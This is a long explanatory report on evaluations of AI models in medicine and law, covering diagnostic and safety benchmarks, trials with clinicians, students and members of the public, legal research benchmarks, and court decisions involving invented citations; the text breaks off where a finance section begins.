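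An assistant with web search could look up the county in the Arkansas case in seconds, but the model's own knowledge still matters. In an example from Artificial Analysis, a model is asked about MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. If it doesn't recognize the abbreviation, it may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol". A model that is confident in a wrong answer may not search at all. The hallucination rate is therefore some guide to how an assistant with search will behave, but it can't replace a test of the whole assistant.

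Each question in AA-Omniscience is also separate, so the test doesn't measure whether a model that first declined to answer would give a figure if the user insisted. Models in the test are told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Most users don't give that instruction, so models might guess more often in ordinary use.

AA-Omniscience gives every wrong answer the same penalty. An invented court citation loses one point, and so does a wrong software version number, even though a programmer may see an error message within seconds and a lawyer may not discover the mistake until a judge looks for the case.

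## What do evaluations in medicine show?

The best AI systems now diagnose written cases more accurately than general physicians do, and physicians write better treatment plans when they can consult a current model. The evidence on people who use assistants on their own is much less favorable. In a randomized study of about 1,300 members of the public, models nearly always named a relevant condition when researchers gave them the whole case, but people who discussed the same case with those models did no better than people who looked it up in their usual way.

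### From licensing exams to HealthBench

Researchers first tested models' medical ability with licensing exams. MedQA, the best-known set, has 12,723 questions in the format of the US exam, and Google's Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on it in 2023 (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, *No-Harm-Jury*, 2026). The paper also cites an analysis in which questions about suicide and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of standard medical benchmarks, so a model could answer all of them dangerously and lose less than one percentage point.

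OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues published in May 2025, uses 5,000 conversations, most of them synthetic, instead of exam questions. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a second model checks whether the answer meets it. The score is the answer's total points, including negative ones, divided by the maximum possible.

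Suppose a man writes that his father has suddenly started slurring his words. A rubric might give 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, 6 for telling him to note when the symptoms began and 4 for explaining why speed matters. It might subtract 8 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous if the cause is bleeding in the brain. An answer that does all four scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. Despite the dangerous advice, it scores higher than an answer that only tells him to call an ambulance at once, which gets 50%.

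Most of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy and completeness, so thorough answers tend to score well. Others reward asking for missing information, recognizing emergencies and admitting uncertainty. When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 reached 46% in August 2025. When Arora and colleagues counted only the worst of 16 answers to each conversation, o3's overall score fell by about a third.

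Physicians who wrote their own replies scored well below the models. This is weak evidence about their clinical skill, because writing long chat replies to strangers is not a normal part of most doctors' work. Physicians who edited the models' replies could improve those from 2024 models, but not those from April 2025 models.

HealthBench Professional (Soskin Hicks et al., 2026) uses real conversations that clinicians had with a chatbot about patient care, documentation and medical research. This makes the questions more realistic, but the grader still judges only the reply, not what the clinician did with it.

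### Diagnosis one step at a time

A doctor also has to find the facts that an exam question would supply. In a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on this skill.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues built a benchmark called *SDBench*. The system under test starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn, it can ask a question, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and releases only what the system requests. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result. A third model then scores the final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests.

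MAI-DxO is a harness that makes one model play five doctors. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), one doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

One case involved a patient with months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and lack of fruit in their diet, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

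On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and web search and 22% without, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The journal cases are an unfair test of doctors in general. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams from several departments normally handle such cases, and the study included neither. The journal also chooses cases because they are puzzling, so a score of 36% doesn't mean that a family doctor is usually wrong.

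In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that those physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft has now addressed the first part of this objection by giving physicians reference materials, which raised their score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind.

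The emergency cases are a fairer comparison because general physicians do see such patients, and the gap there was 33 points. Some of that gap may also come from the simulation. The gatekeeper answers every question from a written record, while a real patient may forget a symptom or misunderstand the question. Doctors in the simulation can't see how ill the patient looks. Hospital staff also write much of a case record while pursuing a diagnosis or after reaching it, so the record probably contains more of the useful findings than a doctor would have had at the start.

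The 83% figure may be a little high for two further reasons. The journal cases are in print, so some of them may have been in the underlying models' training data. Nori and colleagues also report combined results for the validation and test sets, and developers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a system. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a 47-point gap.

A hospital can't assume that its own assistant would do as well. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the earlier version of the study, found that the harness raised the accuracy of ready-made models by 11 points on average. IT之家 reports that much of the improvement in the new study came from better underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best.

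Even at 80%, MAI-DxO gets one in five typical emergency cases wrong, and missing a heart attack lowers its score no more than missing a viral infection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

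A separate study in *Science* used real emergency cases and found a smaller advantage. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) concludes that such models may be useful for second opinions, especially early in care, but only to supplement a physician's judgment until researchers have tested them on new patients.

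### Advice that could cause serious harm

NOHARM, a benchmark from a group led by researchers at Stanford and Harvard, measures failures such as omitting an urgent test from a treatment plan. Even a correct diagnosis doesn't help much when that happens. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* and expanded it in 2026.

The researchers started with questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details that might identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten small changes to each case that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness. The 100 originals and 1,000 variants make up the 1,100 tasks.

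To build the rubrics, the researchers asked eight models for good and bad recommendations and merged the results into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. A 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. The researchers classed the potential harm as severe only if all three physicians agreed, and downgraded it to moderate if they didn't.

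In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. An exam question about the symptoms of an infusion reaction might not have revealed this difference between the models.

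Wu and colleagues tested 20 general models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Responses had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa report that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A filter that blocks dangerous instructions would miss nearly all of these omissions because the text it checks contains nothing dangerous.

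Recommending nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. Even one of the weaker models might therefore be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist.

The percentages measure potential harm under a rubric, not injuries. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was strict about omissions and often penalized answers that left something implied. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might add automatically but a patient might not know to ask about. By contrast, the rule that all three physicians must agree lowers the count of severe errors.

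The 1,100 tasks also provide less information than 1,100 unrelated cases would, because a model that fails on one version of a case tends to fail on the others. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between results on the same case at 0.5 to 0.85. Since each case has 11 versions, the full set is about as informative as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. Small differences between systems are therefore unreliable, but a difference as large as the one between 2.9% and 24.6% is reliable.

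The main score weights errors by severity, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Suppose a case calls for one action of severe importance, two of moderate and four of mild, for a total weight of 44. A plan that omits only the most important action covers 45% of the weight, while one that omits all four mild actions covers 91%. An unweighted checklist would give the first plan six out of seven and the second three out of seven. The final score combines this coverage with a measure of how many of the model's recommendations were appropriate, so a model can't get a high score by recommending everything.

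### Safety and general ability

General benchmarks are only a rough guide to these results. The 2025 version of NOHARM covered 31 models. Their severity-weighted safety scores correlated at 0.61 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at 0.64 with scores on LMArena, where users vote between two answers. Each benchmark therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety scores. Scores on MedQA, the medical exam, had no significant correlation with safety scores. Newer models, larger models and reasoning models were not reliably safer.

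Ten internists who worked on a subset of those cases without AI scored 9.7 points below the safest model but 19.2 points above the weakest. Whether AI was safer than a doctor in 2025 therefore depended on the model.

In the 2026 version, the four clinical tools did better than the leading general models and were less sensitive to small changes in the case. Unlike the clinical tools, the general models performed at their best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan, and a worried parent is unlikely to ask for one. But Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) found that general models beat specialized clinical tools on other medical benchmarks, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a product is better because it was designed for medicine.

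A second model can catch some of the omissions. Wu and colleagues found that review by a model from another company improved plans by an average of 2.6 points more than a model's review of its own work. The last reviewer had to be a strong model, because a weak one could make a good plan worse.

NOHARM uses a model to grade answers, and model graders don't always agree. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a study that found almost no agreement between models on absolute scores, and the five models they used themselves differed widely in how they rated medical answers for harm. NOHARM's grader has a narrower task, which is to decide whether an answer includes an action that physicians have already rated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with physicians was 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.78 between the physicians themselves.

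### Physicians with a model to consult

In practice, a physician usually reads the advice before a patient receives it. Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement in April 2026 with 101 physicians in internal, family, emergency and general medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two with access to web search and medical references but no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any tools they liked, including commercial clinical ones. The researchers varied the order of the conditions.

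Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, whereas in earlier randomized trials, physicians with GPT-4 did no better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with ordinary resources. A stronger model may explain the change, but the task may also explain it, since a model can easily remind someone of a missing follow-up test and NOHARM gives credit for each such reminder.

The physicians could have gained more from GPT-5.4. In the cases where they used the chat window, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and the transcripts include many appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the combined plans would have been better than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice, evidently because the physicians and the model missed different things.

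The number of messages in a conversation had no clear relationship with the quality of the plan. Comparing physicians who used AI with those who ignored it could mislead, because the two groups may have differed in skill or in the difficulty of their cases. The main result avoids this problem by comparing physicians according to the condition the researchers assigned them. But the physicians were volunteers writing about patients they would never meet, and the rubric used to measure the improvement rewards complete plans. The study doesn't show whether patients would recover faster or have fewer complications.

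### Members of the public

People without medical training have more trouble getting useful advice from a model. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios and asked them to imagine being ill. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

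| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure, and were less likely to name a relevant condition.

In more than half of 30 sampled transcripts, the participant's first message left out important details. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Many participants then left that condition out of their answers. Out of 100 people, about 27 lost the relevant condition because it never came up in the conversation, and about 33 more lost it after the model had mentioned it. The model had usually given the second group other suggestions too, and they had no good way to tell which was right.

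Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

The lower figure for the right level of care has a different explanation. The models themselves chose correctly only 56% of the time, so better conversations alone couldn't have solved the problem.

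All three models date from 2024. A current assistant would probably ask more questions and give clearer advice, but it is uncertain how much that would help. The NOHARM physicians had a 2026 model and years of training, and still left good recommendations unused. Merali's consultants had the same difficulty, and their work with the strongest models was worse than what those models produced alone. A better model can more easily find out about missing symptoms, by asking, than get people to use a good answer once it has given one.

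Bean and colleagues also had models play the patients, and these simulated patients did better than the real participants. A company that tests its health assistant only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well it will work.

### Triage and consumer health products

Triage means choosing the right level of care, and a mistake can be fatal. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT designed for health questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues soon tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses.

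ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized familiar ones such as stroke, but told some patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when their breathing was failing or they had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It was also more likely to misjudge borderline cases when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

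An average over all health questions could hide this failure almost completely. Suppose 2% of the people who ask for advice have an emergency. An assistant that underestimates half of those cases but handles everyone else correctly would still be 99% accurate. A test of triage therefore has to report emergencies separately, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

The result applies to one product early in 2026 and to cases that clinicians wrote for the test. A real patient might mention the decisive symptom later in the conversation or not at all. OpenAI has since released several new models.

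Press reports often make tests sound more alarming than they are. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The figure matches an audit by Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*, which rated 19.6% of 250 answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic. Tiller and colleagues questioned the chatbots in February 2025, so the products they tested were more than a year old when the article appeared in June 2026.

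Tiller and colleagues also chose subjects that attract misinformation, including cancer, vaccines and stem cells, and worded questions in ways that might draw out bad answers. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but the results don't show that a fifth of ordinary health answers are dangerous. In a test closer to ordinary use, Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and physicians judged 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model, according to Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa. Those models are also old now.

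### A trial in working clinics

The studies above used written cases or invented patients. Korom and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 40,000 real visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company that worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o, and others did not.

AI Consult automatically checked clinicians' notes and decisions during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red reserved for serious concerns. The clinician could change the plan or ignore the warning. This design avoids much of the trouble seen in the Oxford study, because a trained person has already recorded the symptoms and the tool warns only when something seems wrong.

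Independent physicians reviewed more than 5,000 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 30 in 100 visits had a diagnostic error without the tool, about 25 would have one with it.

Penda's managers also worked to get clinicians to use the tool, for example by having colleagues coach them and by tracking how often they left red warnings unresolved. A clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

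The effect on patients is less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover anyway, so even a useful tool may make little difference to that measure. The study is stronger evidence about care than any benchmark score, but an independent repeat would be useful because OpenAI was involved.

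### Medical uses with little or no evidence

The evidence is strongest for clinicians' use of AI as a second opinion in outpatient care. It doesn't extend easily to hospital wards, where a patient's condition may change by the hour and several people share the decisions. NOHARM used only text and mostly non-urgent problems, so its results don't show how well a system would read a scan or manage a patient in intensive care.

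HealthBench, NOHARM and the Oxford study also don't measure how assistants perform in long-term care, because each test ended after one conversation or one plan. Someone with diabetes may ask an assistant for advice every week for years, and an early mistake about their medication could affect many later answers.

Many doctors use AI for paperwork, such as drafting notes from a recorded visit. HealthBench Professional includes documentation tasks, but its scores don't measure how often doctors sign notes that contain mistakes. If a note omits an allergy, the patient may be harmed months later, when a different doctor relies on it to prescribe a drug.

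## What do evaluations in law show?

Current models answer short legal questions well, but they rarely complete a lawyer's assignment without a mistake or omission. On three separate benchmarks, the best scores are 89% for short questions, 56% for research questions and 21% for complete assignments. In randomized trials, law students worked faster with AI, and with newer tools they also produced better work. But courts keep finding invented cases in documents that lawyers and members of the public file.

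### How GPT-4 did on the bar exam

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile, which would mean it beat about nine out of ten test-takers.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked which test-takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with. OpenAI gave no source for its percentile, and the organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. A score of about 300 reaches the 90th percentile on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

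| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test-takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the relevant one for the claim that a model performs like a qualified lawyer, and it puts GPT-4 slightly below the middle. The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile rejected Martínez's conclusion. But they would need a good reason to prefer the February group, and it's hard to think of one.

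The essay column is the more serious problem for the original claim, because essays are closer to what lawyers do. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but found enough problems with the essay grading to doubt the essay score as well. The exam also tests general principles instead of any particular state's law, so even a top score wouldn't show that a model knows the rules that apply to a client.

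### Short questions with known answers

Hazy Research's *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning* describes LegalBench, a set of 162 tasks from 40 contributors. In one task, the model reads a description of a piece of evidence and decides whether it is hearsay. In another, it reads a statute and decides whether it lets private individuals sue. Other tasks require the model to recall a rule, predict an outcome, interpret a clause, or identify the purpose of an argument.

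Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) in October 2026 with 88.56%, just ahead of Fable 5.1 with 88.51%. Stanford HAI reported that the best score was already 87.4% in early 2026, so the benchmark is largely saturated. Scores vary more by type of task. In Vals AI's breakdown, the best models reach about 92% on spotting issues and drawing conclusions, but no more than 84% on analyzing how an argument works.

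CaseLaw v2 gives the model recent Canadian court decisions and asks, for example, which of them is the best precedent for a new situation. In Vals AI's *CaseLaw* (2026), Grok 4.3 led in May with 79.31%. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated, although the best model still missed a fifth of the marks. The scores had evidently stopped tracking general progress, since GPT 5.5 scored 66% and the much older GPT 4.1 scored 70%. One reason may be that models fall back on general knowledge even when told to use only the documents provided, a problem Stanford HAI describes. Faults in the reference answers or the grading could have the same effect.

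Neither benchmark requires a model to find the relevant law, get the facts from a client, draft a contract or decide whether a case is worth pursuing. Good results on LegalBench poorly predict even how well a model does legal research. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores about one point less than Claude Fable 5.1 on LegalBench, but on a newer test in which models have to find the law themselves, it scores 21% and Fable 5.1 scores 55%.

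### Finding the law and reconciling it

Practicing lawyers wrote the questions and rubrics for that newer test, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). The model can search case law and the web for up to three hours. In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers. The cooling fails, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. It can't, because Virginia law treats this arrangement as a finance lease, under which a business must keep paying once it has accepted the goods.

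An answer counts only if it meets every item in its rubric, which has about nine items on average. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, and three other models each scored 55.29%. Those percentages fit a set of 208 questions, so Gemini led by one question.

The average success rate across all 91 models was 48.8% in health law and 15.9% in family law. Models did worst on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. They got 20.7% of these right, compared with 28.4% of all questions, and every model did worse on them than on the rest. Questions about whether a rule was still in force were only slightly harder than average.

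Law is also hard to test because it differs between jurisdictions and changes over time. The right answer in Virginia may be wrong in Ohio, and a new statute or judgment can make a reference answer outdated. Evaluators therefore have to keep checking the answers, which isn't necessary for a mathematics benchmark.

Lawyers can also disagree about the right answer. One LegalBench question asks where the US rules of civil procedure describe "notice requirements". The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. A model that answered Rule 5, which covers later documents, and mentioned Rule 4 in passing was marked wrong. Vals AI itself calls the question tricky, and a lawyer might reasonably have asked which notice the questioner meant.

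### Complete assignments and the hallucination rule

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, created the Legal Agent Benchmark to test models on whole pieces of legal work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 practice areas. In a public example, the model must review the contracts of a company being acquired and write a report on those that restrict a change of ownership.

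Three models judge each document against the rubric, and the task's score is the share of judges that find every criterion met. The score is zero if the document contains a material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. For example, the report on the contracts scores 67% if two of the three judges pass it, but zero if it also claims that a supplier can cancel after a takeover when the contract contains no such clause.

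| Model, at maximum reasoning setting, early December 2026 | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more criteria than any other model but ranks tenth because it hallucinates so much. If its hallucinations were spread randomly across documents, only about 19% of the documents would have none. The hallucinations probably cluster in certain tasks, so the actual percentage may be higher.

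A separate run of Harvey's private tasks gives a rough idea of how Artificial Analysis' penalty for hallucinations affects scores. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) requires models to meet every criterion but describes no such penalty. In November, Gemini 4 Argon led with 27.1%. Muse Wonder Full scored 23.3%, 10 points more than with the penalty, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely hallucinates, scored 16.3%, almost the same as with it. Muse Wonder Full therefore ranks above GPT-6.2 Astra only without the penalty, as one would expect if the penalty were responsible. But Vals AI warns against comparing the two sets of results, because the harnesses and judges differ. The penalty also can't explain every difference, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower without it, at 5.0%.

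Artificial Analysis added the rule after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the original version, which had no such rule and used a single judge. Claude Fable 5 led that version in July with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. The tasks and judges have also changed, so comparing scores from the two versions doesn't show how much models improved over the autumn.

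In September, OpenAI launched Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6 that is configured for legal research and has its own legal search index (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). Its lead over plain GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the index and configuration help, but the lead is only about seven tasks out of 120. The scores for single practice areas are much less reliable because each is based on five tasks.

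Most of the 79% of documents that failed still meet nearly all the criteria, so a score of 20.8% doesn't mean the rest are useless. Some failures may also be due to flawed criteria. Vals AI reports that Harvey recently removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. If each was in a different task, one task in seven had been impossible to pass. Still, low scores on PRBench and GDPx suggest that current models fail at hard legal work more generally. An invented clause takes longer to fix than most omissions, because somebody has to reread the contracts to find it.

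### Research tools sold to lawyers

Many legal research products search a database of real cases and statutes and put the results into the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and vendors once presented it as a cure for hallucination. *Legal RAG Hallucinations*, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, quotes Casetext promising to eliminate hallucinations and LexisNexis promising "hallucination-free" citations.

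In 2024, researchers, most of them at Stanford, put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and checked the answers by hand (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) summarizes the result as a hallucination rate of 17% to 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often. Some questions deliberately contained false premises, so the rate for a lawyer's ordinary questions may have been lower.

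Retrieval can fail even when every document in the database is real. The search may return a case with similar facts from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may also present the losing side's argument as the court's decision, or cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support. This last error is in one respect more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

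Vendors have since become more careful about what they claim. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, the researcher Charlotin set out to document how they moved from guarantees to slogans such as "trust but verify".

The closest later test is Vals AI's *VLAIR*, from October 2025. It tested ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 US legal research questions. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resources except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who had written them, giving half the weight to accuracy and 40% to the sources cited.

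The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialized products, at 80%, but its sources scored 6 points lower on average. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on questions involving more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's score didn't fall.

The lawyers scored lower partly because they wrote shorter answers, which were more likely to omit something in the reference answer. A client might have preferred the shorter answers. Each product was also told which jurisdiction to search, which lawyers often have to work out for themselves.

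*VLAIR* can't show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved, because it didn't include them. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters has been testing its own product, CoCounsel. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed its work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander is the Thomson Reuters executive responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, so the review is no substitute for an outside test.

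### Law students working with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2023) reports a randomized trial in which law students did legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every task.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) found larger benefits with newer tools. Students did six tasks using o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024), Vincent AI (a legal product that uses retrieval) or no AI. Both tools improved work quality. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

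Students using o1-preview analyzed the problems in more depth but introduced some hallucinations into their finished work, while students using Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. This is a better result for retrieval than the Stanford study's. A likely reason is that students read the tool's output before submitting their work and could remove whatever looked wrong.

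The participants were students doing set exercises, so the trials don't show how much time a practicing lawyer would save after checking every citation for a real client. The trials also used older models. A newer model would probably write a better draft, but people may check its work less carefully if it makes fewer mistakes.

### Invented authorities in court

Lawyers and litigants sometimes file AI-generated text without checking it. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 2,184 decisions in the database on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. At the end of 2025 the total was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

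The US entries include 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer cases, and some entries are only warnings.

Law360 Canada (2026) found 111 Canadian decisions from January 2024 to March 2026 that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. Seven of these decisions were from 2024 and 80 were from 2025.

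These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If US lawyers had made 100,000 such filings in 2026, 361 decisions would be one for every 277 filings, but if they had made 10 million, it would be one for every 27,700. The count of 361 is also incomplete, because an invented case enters the database only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision.

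The rise in fake citations found in court filings doesn't show that AI tools are getting less reliable, because more people may be using the tools and judges have learned to look for such citations. To estimate reliability better, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings and find out which filings involved AI.

The database can't show which tools are safest either. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may appear most often only because more lawyers use it. But the entries do show that lawyers still need to check the output of specialized products. In one federal appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, one such product.

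### People without a lawyer

Someone facing eviction or a custody dispute may use an assistant because they can't afford a lawyer. They may not know that a case can be overturned, or where to check whether it has been, whereas a lawyer who gets a doubtful answer can look up the case and is professionally responsible for the filing.

People may also find an assistant's advice more persuasive than a lawyer's. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025), members of the public read legal advice from a language model and from lawyers. When participants didn't know which was which, they said they were more willing to act on the model's advice. The study didn't measure whether the advice would have served them well.

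The benchmarks above are a poor guide for these users because lawyers wrote the questions. The question about the trailers gives the state, the lease terms, and the fact that the company received the purchase contract before signing. That last fact helps make the agreement a finance lease, and few people without legal training would think to mention it. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public often left out important symptoms, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better with legal facts. On *Legal Research Bench*, models did worst in family law, an area where many people have no lawyer.

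Mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose an assistant tells an injured worker that they have three years to sue when the limit is two. The answer seems clear and helpful, and the worker has no reason to doubt it until a court dismisses the claim as too late.

Researchers could test whether assistants help such people by randomly offering one to some tenants with real disputes and comparing how many in each group keep their homes or recover their deposits.

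## What do evaluations in finance show?

Current models are good at finding and summarizing facts in company accounts, but on questions that require building a financial model, even the best earn less than a quarter of the credit. On difficult bank customer-service tasks, the best models succeed about half the time. On a strict test of UK money questions, the average model gave a correct and complete answer 43% of the time. An analyst can catch mistakes by checking figures against the accounts, but mistakes are harder to catch when a bank's AI agent changes a customer's account immediately or a saver acts on an answer without checking it.

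### Fixed questions about tax and loans

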